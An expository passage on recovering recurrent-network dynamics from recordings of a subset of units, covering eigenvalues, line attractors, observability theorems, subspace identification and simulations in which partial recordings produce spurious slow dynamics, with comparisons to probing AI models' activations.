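# Recovering a recurrent network's dynamics from a sample of its units, and what this means for interpreting AI models

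## Recurrent networks, system identification and partial observation

System identification means inferring how a system works from records of its inputs and outputs. Neuroscientists apply it to recurrent networks, in which the units' next activity depends on their current activity as well as on outside input. A unit is anything whose activity changes over time, such as a neuron or one of the numbers that make up an AI model's internal activations. Neuroscientists usually record some neurons, fit an artificial network to the recording, and study that network instead of the tissue because it is much easier to run, alter and take apart.

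The recording is nearly always incomplete. Current techniques capture up to tens of thousands of neurons at once, but Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues note in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* that this is still a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits. The circuit's neurons that are missing from the recording are its unobserved units. Anyone who has an AI model's weights can record the whole model, but researchers studying either system still have to work out what recorded activity reveals about the mechanism that produced it.

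### The rate equation

Much of the theory starts from one equation for how activity changes:

τ dx/dt = −x + Jx + bu

Here x is the list of all the units' activities at one moment, and dx/dt is how fast each is changing. The term −x makes a unit's activity decay toward zero when nothing drives it, and the time constant τ sets how quickly. Fee, in the MIT lecture *Neural Integrators*, puts τ at around 100 milliseconds for neurons. J is the connectivity matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the strength with which unit j drives unit i, so Jx is the total drive each unit receives from the network. The last term is the outside input u, which the weights b distribute over the units. Real neurons do not respond in strict proportion to their drive, so many models replace Jx with Jf(x), where f is a curve that flattens out at high and low activity.

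The list x is the state of the network if x and the input together determine what happens next. For a brain, treating x as the state is a simplification, because the future of a real circuit may also depend on ion levels, neurotransmitters and the condition of individual ion channels, and no circuit is isolated from the rest of the brain (Khona and Fiete, 2021, *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*). Khona and Fiete accept firing rates as the state when they are enough to predict how the circuit evolves over the period of interest, typically seconds.

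### Eigenvalues and time constants

Fee notes that people can hold their eyes at a chosen angle in the dark for 10 or 20 seconds, although an input's effect on the individual neurons involved fades within a fraction of a second. Feedback can make the effect last longer. Without input, a single unit that excites itself with strength W follows τ dx/dt = −x + Wx, or τ dx/dt = −(1 − W)x, so its activity decays with a longer time constant, τ/(1 − W). Kleinfeld (2022) calculates in the lecture notes *Linear recurrent networks* that stretching 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds requires W = 0.99, and that a small error, to W = 1.01, makes the activity grow without limit.

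The same arithmetic covers whole networks, with patterns of activity in place of single units. For most connectivity matrices there are certain patterns, the eigenvectors, that J sends back in the same shape, only scaled by a number L, the eigenvalue. Each such pattern behaves like one self-exciting unit, and if L is a real number its time constant is

τ/(1 − L)

A pattern with L = 0.9 therefore lasts ten times as long as the activity of an isolated unit. At L = 0 the pattern fades with the unit's own τ, and at negative L it fades faster. At L = 1 it does not fade, and above 1 it grows. When the eigenvalues form a complex pair, the pattern oscillates and the real part of L determines its decay.

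Fee's smallest example has two neurons that excite each other with strength 1. If both are equally active, each receives exactly what it loses, so this pattern has L = 1 and persists. If one is above baseline and the other equally far below, each pushes the other back toward baseline, so this pattern has L = −1 and fades in half the usual time. If the first neuron starts at 1 and the second at 0, both settle at one half, because the activity they share persists while the difference between them fades.

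Artificial networks usually update in discrete steps, so their eigenvalues convert to time constants differently. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) gives the time constant as |1/log|λ|| steps, where λ is an eigenvalue of the update itself. An eigenvalue of 1 still means no decay, but an eigenvalue of 0 now means that the pattern is gone after one step.

### Fixed points, line attractors and non-normal networks

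A fixed point is a state at which dx/dt is zero, like a ball at rest. At the bottom of a bowl, the ball returns after a small push, so the fixed point is stable. On a hilltop, any push sends it away, so the fixed point is unstable. On a mountain pass, or saddle, the ball returns when pushed in some directions and rolls away when pushed in others. Khona and Fiete define an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow, and a stable fixed point is the simplest kind. If every pair of units in a network is connected equally strongly in both directions, we can write down an energy, corresponding to the ball's height, that decreases as the network's activity changes.

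If the bowl is stretched into a long valley with a level floor, the ball rolls down and stays wherever it comes to rest along the floor. This continuous line of fixed points is called a line attractor, and it can store a quantity that varies continuously, such as the angle of an eye. A linear network needs one eigenvalue equal to 1 and all others well below 1 to have a line attractor. No biological network could have an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so the realistic version is an approximate line attractor, in which one pattern of activity fades far more slowly than the rest.

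A network can also remember something for ten seconds without a self-sustaining pattern of activity. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009) showed that networks can store information by passing activity through a chain of states, much as people in a row hand along a bucket that none of them holds for long. The memory lasts until the activity reaches the end of the chain.

If each unit drives only the next one, with strength 1, and the first unit starts at 1 and the others at 0, the activity of unit n is (t/τ)ⁿ⁻¹e^(−t/τ)/(n − 1)!. This is a bump that peaks at time (n − 1)τ. The sum over the whole chain stays close to 1 until the bump reaches the end. With 100 units and τ = 100 milliseconds, that takes about ten seconds, about as long as the single unit's memory lasted with W = 0.99. But every eigenvalue of the chain is zero, which on its own would suggest that the network forgets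 within a tenth of a second or so.

Such a network is non-normal, which formally means that the eigenvectors of its connectivity are not at right angles to one another (Christodoulou, Vogels and Agnes, 2022, *Regimes and mechanisms of transient amplification in abstract and biological neural networks*). In practice, patterns feed one another in sequence, and activity can grow along the way. If one unit drives a second with strength 10, a starting activity of 1 in the first produces a peak of about 3.7 in the second before both fade, again with all eigenvalues at zero. The wiring doesn't have to look like a chain, because the links can be patterns spread over all the neurons. The diagram then shows dense connections in both directions, and the sequence appears only after a change of coordinates.

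When some units in the chain are not recorded, the recorded activity may no longer be a state, because it may not determine what happens next. Suppose an experimenter records only the first and last of the 100 units. Five seconds after the start, both are silent, as they would be in a chain that nobody had stimulated, but only in the stimulated chain is the last unit about to become active.

### Looking for attractors in a fitted network

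One can draw the flow of a two-unit network, but finding the fixed points of a thousand-unit network requires a numerical search. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) introduced the standard method. If the network's equation is dx/dt = F(x), let q(x) = ½|F(x)|², which is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. A computer then adjusts x to minimize q, starting from many different states that the network visits while running. The search also finds slow points, where the flow is tiny but not zero. At each point found, one computes the Jacobian, the matrix of how a small change in each unit alters the velocity of every unit. For the rate equation, the Jacobian's eigenvalues are (L − 1)/τ. A pattern decays if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative and grows if it is positive.

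Sussillo and Barak tried this on a network of 1,000 units that they had trained to remember three independent bits. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. To check that the saddles influenced the network's behavior, they took an input pulse that flips one bit and raised its strength in small steps from zero to the normal level. As the pulse grew stronger, the network's path came closer to a saddle between the two memories, until the network crossed to the new memory.

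Others have since used the method widely. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) applied it to networks that judge whether a text is favourable, and found a line attractor. In those two cases, the method was applied directly to the network of interest, and every weight was known. Neuroscientists run the same search on models fitted to recordings, as *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery of latent features from neural activity* (2023) did from 1,024 starting states per model. The analyst has to choose the speed below which a state counts as slow enough. *JEDI* (2026) set this tolerance at 10⁻¹⁵ for a benchmark task and at 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex. A more serious difficulty is that the search describes the fitted model, which may contain attractors that the recorded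 circuit lacks.

### Four things one may claim to have recovered

"The model captures the circuit" can mean several things, and it helps to rank them by how hard they are to achieve.

1. Predictions of the recorded activity. The model reproduces what the recorded units did, preferably on data it was not fitted to.
2. The state. From the model's internal variables one can read off the quantities that determine what the real system does next, including ones that nobody recorded.
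3. The dynamics, including attractors. The model's state moves as the real one does, with the same fixed points and time constants, and it returns or fails to return after a push in the same way.
4. The connectivity. The model gives the strength with which each unit drives each other unit.

Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested the lower three separately. They trained models on simulated current and voltage from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how a nerve cell fires, and then checked whether a model predicted the response, whether its variables revealed the cell's unrecorded ones, and whether those variables changed at the right rates. A model can pass the second test and fail the third, because its variables can give the cell's correct state at each moment even if the model is wrong about how that state changes.

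Inferring connectivity from dynamics is also difficult, because networks with different connections can share the same time constants. If a linear network has activity x and connectivity J, then for any invertible matrix T the mixed variables y = Tx obey a rate equation of the same form, with connectivity TJT⁻¹. This matrix has the same eigenvalues as J, and hence the same time constants, but its individual entries can be entirely different. Many models of neural recordings are latent variable models, which explain a large number of recorded units by a few unrecorded variables. They use mixed coordinates of this kind, so at best they recover the time constants and attractors, but not which neuron drives which. Recording every unit does not fully remove the problem, because a network that visits only a few patterns of activity provides little evidence about connections that would matter in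 other patterns. Qian and colleagues consider it extremely challenging to infer the exact connections from activity alone, even with every relevant neuron recorded, and describe recovering the qualitative dynamics as the more modest hope.

### Where a probe stands

Researchers who study AI models mostly start from a different instrument. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read some property off a model's internal activations, for example whether a sentence is positive or negative. In the usual linear form, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give, the prediction is

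ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer, W and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and g converts the result into a number or a set of probabilities. High accuracy means that the property is decodable from the activations. It does not mean that the model uses it, since later layers may ignore the information. Even decodability needs a check, because a flexible enough probe can work the property out for itself or fit noise. One remedy is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does.

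A probe therefore belongs on the second rung, and usually on only part of it, because it reads just one property of the state. Its formula doesn't describe how h changes, so it does not model dynamics. For example, the two ten-second memories store a value in different ways. In the self-exciting unit the value is the unit's activity, and in the chain it is the sum over 100 units. A linear probe would read the value accurately from either one while the memory lasts, but its accuracy would not show which mechanism had kept the value there.

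Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, which other methods must then test, and advise against using probes alone to support claims about mechanism. Fitted models of neural circuits can lead to similar overreach from an even weaker result, because a close match to the recording can be mistaken for evidence of an attractor. Both fields therefore need to know when a weaker result supports a stronger claim.

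## Theorems: what part of a system can reveal about the whole

The recent history of the recorded activity often determines what happens next even when the activity at one moment does not, because the unobserved units have influenced that history. In the 1960s, control engineers worked out the conditions under which this holds for linear systems.

Take a network of two units that updates in discrete steps, and suppose that an experimenter records only unit 1. At each step unit 1 keeps half of its activity and receives all of unit 2's, while unit 2 keeps 0.8 of its own and receives nothing. The connectivity matrix of this network, which we can call network A, has rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.8). A single reading of unit 1 reveals nothing about unit 2. Two successive readings, y(t) and y(t+1), determine it, because unit 2 must have supplied whatever unit 1 did not keep from the step before:

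x₂(t) = y(t+1) − 0.5 y(t)

Engineers call a system observable if its outputs determine its state in this way. For a linear system x(t+1) = Mx(t) with outputs y = Cx, where C specifies which units or mixtures of units the experimenter records, the successive outputs are Cx, CMx, CM²x and so on. A system with n state variables is observable exactly when the matrices C, CM, …, CMⁿ⁻¹, stacked on top of each other, have rank n. This means that only the zero state produces an output of zero at every step.

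Network A fails the test if the experimenter records unit 2 instead, since unit 2 decays by a factor of 0.8 per step whatever unit 1 does. More generally, the experimenter can't detect a unit that influences no recorded unit, directly or through others. Symmetry can also hide variables. *Finite Sample Analysis of MIMO Systems Identification* (Sun, Li and Mo, 2023) simulated heat spreading across a square plate with 16 grid points, four heaters and one sensor in the middle. In this layout, only three combinations of the 16 temperatures both respond to the heaters and affect the sensor.

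### From a recording to a model

The rank test requires M, which an experimenter doesn't have. In 1966, B. L. Ho and Rudolf Kálmán published a method that constructs a suitable M from inputs and outputs alone. *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory* (Oymak and Ozay, 2018) analyses the following version of it for a system x(t+1) = Mx(t) + Bu(t) with outputs y = Cx.

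1. Estimate how the outputs respond to a brief pulse of input. In a system at rest, the responses at successive steps are CB, CMB, CM²B and so on. If the input was not a pulse, a linear regression of the outputs on recent inputs gives the same numbers.
2. Arrange the responses in a Hankel matrix H, in which each row is the row above moved on by one step.
3. Find the rank of H. Past inputs can affect future outputs only through the state, so H is the product of the stack from the observability test, O, and a second matrix, Q = [B, MB, M²B, …], which describes how inputs reach the state. If the system is observable and the inputs can reach every part of the state, the rank equals the number of state variables.
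4. Factor H into O and Q. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into patterns ordered by strength. One keeps the n strongest.
5. Obtain the model. C is the top block of O and B is the first block of Q. Moving H on by one more step gives OMQ, and dividing out O and Q leaves M.

The method also works on a network that simply decays from some starting state, which then plays the part of B. If unit 1 of network A starts at 1 and unit 2 at 0.15, the recording of unit 1 is 1, 0.65, 0.445, 0.319, 0.236 and so on. The Hankel matrix has rows (1, 0.65, 0.445), (0.65, 0.445, 0.319) and (0.445, 0.319, 0.236). Up to rounding, the third row is 1.3 times the second minus 0.4 times the first, so the rank is 2 and the system has two state variables. The same relation holds all along the recording:

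y(t+2) = 1.3 y(t+1) − 0.4 y(t)

A decay of the form λᵗ satisfies this if λ² = 1.3λ − 0.4, which gives λ = 0.8 and λ = 0.5. These are the eigenvalues of network A, with time constants of about 4.5 and 1.4 steps. One unit's decay was therefore enough to count the units and find both time constants.

Subspace methods are closely related but do not use the pulse responses. One of them, MOESP, which Sun and colleagues also analyse, stacks past inputs and outputs in one matrix and future outputs in another, then uses regression to remove whatever the future inputs explain. Any remaining link between past and future must pass through the state, so a singular value decomposition of that link gives O. The top block of O is again C, and comparing O with a copy of itself shifted by one time step gives M.

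### Two networks behind one recording

Step 4 has more than one answer, because for any invertible matrix T, the factors OT and T⁻¹Q fit equally well and give T⁻¹MT in place of M. The method therefore finds the dynamics only up to a change of coordinates, so it recovers the eigenvalues of M but not the individual connections.

Network B has rows (0.65, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.65), so its two units drive each other equally. Its first row gives unit 2 as x₂(t) = (y(t+1) − 0.65 y(t))/0.15. Putting this into the second row and simplifying gives y(t+2) = 1.3 y(t+1) − 0.4 y(t), exactly as in network A. The two networks then produce identical recordings from suitable starting states:

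| Step | Unit 1 in both networks | Unit 2 in network A | Unit 2 in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.120 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.096 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 0.319 | 0.077 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.236 | 0.061 | 0.174 |

For every state of network A, not only the starting values used here, there is a state of network B that gives unit 1 the same activity from then on. In that state, unit 1 has the same value as in A, and unit 2 equals A's unit 2 divided by 0.15, minus unit 1. No one can therefore distinguish the networks using only a recording of unit 1's free decay, however long or precise it is.

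Yet the two networks work differently. In network A, the slow decay belongs to unit 2 alone and would continue without the connection to unit 1. In network B, it comes from mutual excitation, and without the connections between them both units would decay by a factor of 0.65 per step. Network B is symmetric, while network A is non-normal and can amplify activity. If A starts with unit 1 at 0 and unit 2 at 1, unit 1 climbs to 1.3 before it fades. A known pulse to unit 1, with both units initially at rest, would distinguish the networks. After a pulse of size 1, unit 1's next two values would be 0.5 and 0.25 in network A, and 0.65 and 0.445 in network B.

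The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of unobserved units. When m units of an observable linear network with n units are recorded, the changes of coordinates that leave the recorded units unchanged have n(n − m) free parameters. For example, recording 10 of 100 units during free decay determines 1,000 numbers, but the connectivity matrix has 10,000 entries, so 9,000 parameters remain free.

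### Takens's theorem

The mathematician Floris Takens proved a counterpart for nonlinear systems in 1981. Suppose that the state moves on a smooth, bounded surface of dimension d, following a smooth deterministic rule that can also run backwards. An observer measures a single smooth quantity y without noise and collects 2d + 1 successive values:

(y(t), y(t+1), …, y(t+2d))

For a generic rule and a generic y, the map from states to these lists is an embedding: different states always give different lists, and the map is smooth in both directions. "Generic" means that a suitable tiny change in the rule or in y would remove any exception. Using 2d + 1 dimensions leaves room to avoid crossings. For example, a closed curve (d = 1) may cross itself on a sheet of paper, where a small nudge only moves the crossing, but in 2d + 1 = 3 dimensions a small nudge separates the strands.

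The lists then move as the original state does, in different coordinates. They have the same fixed points with the same stability, the same cycles, and the same eigenvalues at each fixed point. Distances and angles can change, and the individual connections still cannot be recovered. Linear systems need only n values rather than 2n + 1. In the coordinates y(t) and y(t+1), networks A and B are both described by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−0.4, 1.3).

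Neural recordings meet the theorem's conditions poorly. They are noisy, nobody knows d in advance, and circuits receive outside input. Later mathematicians extended the theorem to such driven systems, and Zang and colleagues note that the conditions for reconstruction depend on the input as well as on the dynamics and the quantity observed. Real wiring can also be one of the exceptions to the theorem, for example when the recorded unit is upstream of the rest. The theorem sets no limit on how much reconstruction magnifies noise. If each reading of unit 1 may be off by 0.01, the value computed for unit 2 may be off by 0.015 in network A but by 0.11 in network B, where the connection that carries the information is weaker.

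### Why a random sample of neurons may be enough

Neuroscientists usually record hundreds of neurons rather than one, so they can ask whether the sample already gives the right picture without using its past activity. When animals repeat a simple task and experimenters average over trials, a handful of patterns accounts for most of the activity of hundreds of neurons. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, ask whether recording more neurons would reveal more patterns.

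Their answer depends on the task. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, define the neural task complexity, or NTC, as the range of each task parameter divided by the distance over which activity changes appreciably, multiplied over all parameters, with a constant in front. For a single reach of duration T, time is the only parameter, and

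NTC = √(2/π) · T/τ

where τ is now the time that the population's activity takes to change appreciably. A reach of 600 milliseconds with τ = 100 milliseconds has an NTC of about 5. Gao and colleagues prove that the NTC is an upper limit on the number of dimensions the averaged activity can explore, since a path that cannot turn quickly has no time to visit more. If an animal keeps repeating one simple task, recording more neurons will not reveal more dimensions.

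The second part of the theory treats recording a subset of neurons as a random projection, like the shadow of a wire sculpture on a wall. If the activity is oriented randomly with respect to the individual neurons, the shadow keeps the distances between states nearly intact once the number of recorded neurons M is large enough:

M ∝ K log(NTC)

K is the number of task parameters, for example two (direction and time) if an animal reaches in various directions. The formula does not include the total number of neurons in the circuit. With K fixed, raising the NTC from 10 to 10,000 only quadruples the number of neurons required. This is encouraging because the number of neurons that researchers can record has doubled only about every 7.4 years. Gao and colleagues calculate that at this rate, recording all the neurons in such circuits would take one or two centuries to achieve. They confirmed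 the theory's predictions in the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys reaching in eight directions, although such a test can only compare small samples with larger ones, not with the whole cortex.

The random orientation is an assumption about the brain, and it fails if a few specialised neurons carry one of the dimensions. The guarantee also covers only the shape of the averaged paths, not how the circuit would respond if its activity were pushed off them. That response is what distinguishes an attractor from a path that the activity merely follows.

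Gao and Ganguli also simulated the dynamics of a linear network of 5,000 units whose connectivity confined its activity to six dimensions. They drove the network with noise and applied subspace identification to a sample of its units. The method recovered the network's eigenvalues only past a sharp boundary, which depended on both the number of units sampled and the length of the recording, so more of one could make up for less of the other. The theory predicted the location of this boundary.

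Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, reach a less comfortable estimate for slow dynamics. In their framework, a circuit computes with a few latent variables, each a weighted sum of all the neurons' activity, and the variables are again fixed only up to an invertible matrix. They analysed a simple network with two stable states and asked how well one could estimate the rate at which its single latent variable grows near the midpoint between them. With N_obs neurons recorded out of a much larger number, the error scales as

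error ∝ τ_latent / √N_obs

where τ_latent is the latent variable's time scale. To keep the error constant, an experimenter who wants to study dynamics 100 times slower needs 10,000 times as many neurons. Dinc and colleagues conclude that recordings of a few thousand neurons may be enough to decode what a population represents at one moment, while predicting its path over seconds may take millions.

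This doesn't contradict the logarithm in Gao and Ganguli's formula, which describes where the states lie rather than how fast they change. A slow time constant depends on a small difference between feedback and decay, as in the self-exciting unit with W = 0.99, and a small estimation error can exceed that difference. However, the estimate of millions relies on a scaling derived from a one-dimensional example close to a single point, and Dinc and colleagues acknowledge that fully treating partial recordings is a hard problem of its own.

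Can any such theorem recover the connections themselves? Kiran and Pereira (2025), in *Unique Reconstruction From Mean-Field Measurements*, show that it is possible under strong conditions. Their experimenter records P weighted sums of the activity of all N nodes, with P smaller than N, and pulses each node in turn while the network is at rest. One step after a pulse, only that node and the nodes it drives can be active. If no node drives more than Δ others, the unknown state has at most Δ + 1 nonzero entries, and

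P > 2Δ + 1

suitably mixed sums determine it uniquely. For 1,000 nodes that each drive at most ten others, 22 sums suffice, along with 1,000 separate pulses. The sums have to include every node, though. A recording of some neurons gives all the others a weight of zero, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### What an experiment leaves unexcited

Most experiments excite far less of a circuit than one pulse per node would. Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026), in *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, worked out what a single experiment can determine even with noiseless recordings of every state variable. Starting from an initial state x₀, with inputs that enter through B, a linear system can only reach combinations of x₀, B, Mx₀, MB, M²x₀, M²B and so on, which they call the visible subspace. If the input varies enough to explore this subspace fully, the data determine B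 and the dynamics inside the subspace, but do not constrain the dynamics outside it. If k of the n dimensions are visible, n(n − k) free parameters remain.

Suppose that both units of network B start at 1 and that the experimenter now records both. Both decay as 1, 0.8, 0.64, so the difference between them stays at zero. Any matrix whose rows each add up to 0.8 fits this recording perfectly, including one for two unconnected units that each keep 0.8 of their activity. Here n = 2 and k = 1, so two of the matrix's four entries are free. A second experiment that started the units at different levels would determine the matrix.

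Ulusarslan and colleagues tested how much the starting state matters in random sparse systems that the inputs could not fully reach. When about a quarter of the entries in the initial state were nonzero, 27 percent of the cases were fully identifiable, compared with practically all of them when every entry was nonzero. If a system is not fully identifiable, a fitting method will return one of the many matrices that match the data, often with no sign that there are others.

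Weak excitation makes a system harder to learn too, even if noise reaches every part of it. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (Tsiamis and Pappas, 2021) also assumes that the full state is recorded. In one of its examples, unit 3 drives unit 2 with strength β, unit 2 drives unit 1 with strength α, and noise enters only at units 1 and 3. As β shrinks toward zero, unit 2 becomes barely active and has almost no effect on unit 1, so the amount of data needed to estimate α grows without limit.

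Ruling out such nearly disconnected systems does not remove the difficulty. Tsiamis and Pappas prove that for some classes of linear systems with n state variables, any method whatsoever needs at least

(4ⁿ⁻³ / 3ε²) · log(1/δ)

samples to estimate the worst system in the class to within ε with probability 1 − δ. Going from 10 units to 20 raises this bound about a millionfold. The hard cases are long chains with weak links, in which a signal that enters at one end shrinks at every step.

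This is a worst case. According to the same paper, if noise or input reaches every state variable directly, the amount of data that ordinary least squares needs grows only polynomially with n. The data requirement depends on how many steps the excitation takes to reach the most remote part of the system. In simulations of a chain with inputs at every second unit, it was much smaller and grew polynomially. A circuit in which every neuron receives its own noise would therefore be among the easier cases, as long as every neuron is also recorded.

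### Recoverable in principle and recovered by the usual fit

Unobserved variables cause the same difficulty even when the excitation is good. In exact arithmetic, the Hankel matrix of the two-unit example has rank 2, but its singular values are about 1.64 and 0.04, so errors of a few hundredths in the recording could hide the second state variable. Sums of decaying exponentials with slightly different rates look much alike, and more so as the number of terms grows.

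Sun and colleagues proved this for all unbiased methods. For systems with n state variables, p inputs, m outputs and real eigenvalues that do not produce growth, the data needed to estimate the eigenvalues to a fixed accuracy grows faster than any power of n/(pm). This holds even if the experimenter already knows B and C. Recording more outputs helps, and making one long recording instead of many short ones apparently helps too.

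In the heated-plate test, the Ho–Kalman and MOESP methods were used to estimate only three eigenvalues, with measurement noise as strong as the input signals. After 10,000 simulated runs, the error was still above 0.3, even though no eigenvalue was larger than 0.85. Sun and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing zero for every eigenvalue. That seems too harsh if the errors were near 0.3, since guessing zero would give an error of 0.85. However, more runs brought little improvement.

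Predicting the outputs is much easier. Oymak and Ozay show that for a stable system with no internal noise, the amount of data needed to approximate its entire response to inputs does not depend on the number of state variables, because the response fades and a limited number of its steps is enough. Data that is far too little to find the eigenvalues can therefore be enough to predict accurately what the recorded units will do.

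The theorems also assume the best use of the data, which a standard fit may not make. A simple approach gives the model one unit for each recorded unit and trains it to predict the next step from the current one. In the example, this means fitting y(t+1) = a·y(t) to unit 1. On the complete, noiseless recording, least squares gives a = 0.68, which is neither 0.8 nor 0.5. The fitted time constant is about 2.6 steps, while the network's slowest is 4.5. More data can't correct this, because the calculation already uses all of it. Fitting y(t+1) to the last two values instead gives exactly 1.3 and −0.4, so the recording contained the information, but the first model couldn't represent it.

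The training method can also fail. Ulusarslan and colleagues ran four fitting methods on simulated ten-dimensional systems and measured the error inside the visible subspace, where the theorem guarantees a unique answer. Without noise, three methods that solve for the matrices by algebra or regression recovered that part almost exactly. The fourth, a linear model trained by gradient descent as neural networks are, was less accurate and did not fully reproduce even its training data. They suspect that the cause is the optimization, which searches step by step for an answer that the other methods compute directly.

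## Simulated networks: false attractors when most units are unobserved

In network A, a model with one unit per recorded unit underestimated the longest time constant. In larger networks, the same kind of model can err in the other direction and show slow patterns that do not exist. Simulations can expose such errors because the experimenter knows the network's true dynamics. The experimenter builds one network, the teacher, records some of its units, fits a second network, the student, to the recording, and compares the two. Qian and colleagues used this approach to test whether a student can distinguish a circuit with a line attractor from one without.

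### Two integrators, one diagnosis

Their first two teacher networks each had 500 units and kept a running total of a fluctuating input. One was an approximate line attractor, in which a single pattern of activity had an eigenvalue of 0.999 and therefore a time constant of 1,000τ. All other patterns had eigenvalues of 0.2 and faded almost as fast as activity in an isolated unit.

The other teacher was a feedforward chain of 500 patterns, so every eigenvalue was zero. A random rotation spread each pattern over all the units. Every pattern also had a weaker direct link to the last pattern in the chain, and these shortcuts kept the activity mostly within a few dimensions, as in the line attractor.

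The difference matters to biologists because a chain, unlike a line attractor, tolerates small errors in its connections.

Qian and colleagues recorded 25 units of each teacher, or 5 percent, for a period of 50τ. They then fitted a latent variable model with linear dynamics and five latent variables, and supplied it with the exact input. To decide whether the fitted model contained a line attractor, they used a score that Nair and colleagues had proposed in 2023 for recordings from the hypothalamus:

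score = log₂(τ₁/τ₂)

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the model's longest and second-longest time constants. A score of 1 means that the slowest pattern lasts twice as long as the next, and Nair and colleagues took a score above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. This threshold is low enough that Network A, which retains information for only a few steps, would pass it with a score of 1.6.

The line attractor teacher has a true score of 9.6, and the chain teacher has a true score of 0. The students reproduced the recorded activity of both very well, and both students scored above 6, so their slowest pattern outlasted the next by a factor of more than 64. This is the right diagnosis for the line attractor, although the student underestimated the long time constant, which is perhaps unsurprising because the recording covered only a twentieth of it. The diagnosis is wrong for the chain, and the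 error is too large for a stricter threshold to fix.

Five variables that pass activity along in sequence can sustain it for only about 5τ. A student model that small can produce a longer memory only if some activity pattern has an eigenvalue close to 1.

### What the fit computes

To make the error easier to analyse, Qian and colleagues replaced the input with independent random noise at every unit, which helps the experimenter because it pushes the activity in all directions. They also gave the student one unit per recorded unit, the correct τ, and a very long recording.

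The teacher obeys the rate equation τ dx/dt = −x + Jx + noise. For the recorded units, the experimenter can calculate τ dx/dt + x, which is their total input from the network and the noise. The fitted matrix Ĵ is the one that predicts this input from the recorded activity with the smallest squared error. Qian and colleagues also penalise large weights slightly, but the formulas here omit that penalty.

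1. The least-squares answer is the average product of the quantity to be predicted and the recorded activity, divided by the covariance of the recorded activity.
2. The quantity to be predicted is Jx plus noise. The noise arriving at any moment is unrelated to the activity at that moment, so its contribution averages out.
3. The average product of Jx and x is JS, where S is the covariance matrix of all the units. The experimenter has only the rows and columns that belong to recorded units.

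The student's connectivity is therefore

Ĵ = (JS)ᵣᵣ (Sᵣᵣ)⁻¹

where the subscript r stands for recorded units. If the experimenter records every unit, S cancels and Ĵ equals J. Otherwise, with u for unobserved units, multiplying out JS gives

Ĵ = Jᵣᵣ + Jᵣᵤ Sᵤᵣ (Sᵣᵣ)⁻¹

The first term is the true connections among the recorded units. In the second, Sᵤᵣ(Sᵣᵣ)⁻¹ gives the best linear estimate of the unobserved activity from the recorded activity at the same moment. The fit therefore attributes the drive from unobserved units to the recorded units that fluctuate with them. In ordinary regression, this error is called omitted-variable bias.

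### A two-unit example

Suppose that unit 2 drives unit 1 with strength b, that there are no other connections, and that the experimenter records only unit 1. Scale the noise so that an isolated unit has a variance of 1. Unit 2 then has a variance of 1, its covariance with unit 1 is b/2, and unit 1 has a variance of 1 + b²/2. Unit 1 does not excite itself, so the correct answer is zero. The fit gives

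b · (b/2) / (1 + b²/2) = b²/(2 + b²)

For b = 4 this is 0.89, which gives a time constant of 9τ. Both true eigenvalues are zero, so both true time constants are τ. In the slides for their talk, Qian and colleagues call the false self-connection a "spurious autapse" (an autapse is a synapse from a neuron onto itself).

For a single recorded unit in any such linear network, the formula reduces to 1 − 1/variance. The student receives the same noise as the teacher, and with only one unit it can produce large fluctuations only if its activity decays more slowly. When the teacher's fluctuations are large because the network amplifies noise, the student therefore reproduces them through slow decay instead.

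The recording contains evidence against this in unit 1's autocovariance, which is the average product of the unit's activity at two moments separated by a given lag. With the lag t in units of τ, the true autocovariance is e⁻ᵗ(9 + 8t), and the student's is 9e⁻ᵗᐟ⁹.

| Lag (in units of τ) | True autocovariance | Student's autocovariance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.1 | 8.87 | 8.90 |
| 1 | 6.25 | 8.05 |
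| 2 | 3.38 | 7.21 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 5.16 |

The two curves start at the same height and with the same slope, because the fit uses only the activity and its rate of change at the same moment. By a lag of 5, the student's value is about 16 times too high. Running this student and comparing its slow fluctuations with the recording would show that something was wrong. A student with a second variable could match the whole curve.

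### Where the fit can be trusted

The exaggeration depends on the teacher being non-normal. For normal teachers, whose eigenvectors are at right angles, Qian and colleagues proved that the real parts of the student's eigenvalues all lie between the smallest and largest real parts of the teacher's. This holds for any number of recorded units if the recording is long enough. The student's slowest pattern therefore cannot last longer than the teacher's.

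For example, suppose two units excite each other with strength 0.8, so the slower pattern has a time constant of 5τ. Recording only one of them gives a self-excitation of 0.64 and a time constant of 2.8τ. The self-excitation is 0.8 × 0.8, the strength of the route from unit 1 through unit 2 and back. In any symmetric network, Ĵ consists of the true connections among recorded units plus all the routes that lead through unobserved units and return. Self-excitation is a fair summary of these routes because signals do return along them, whereas in the previous example no signal that leaves unit 1 comes back.

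A symmetric line attractor survives heavy undersampling. Suppose that its largest eigenvalue is 1 − ε, that the slow pattern is spread evenly over the n units, and that no eigenvalue is negative. If the experimenter records m units, the student's largest eigenvalue falls short of the teacher's by at most about

ε · (n/m) · (1 + L₂)/(1 − L₂)

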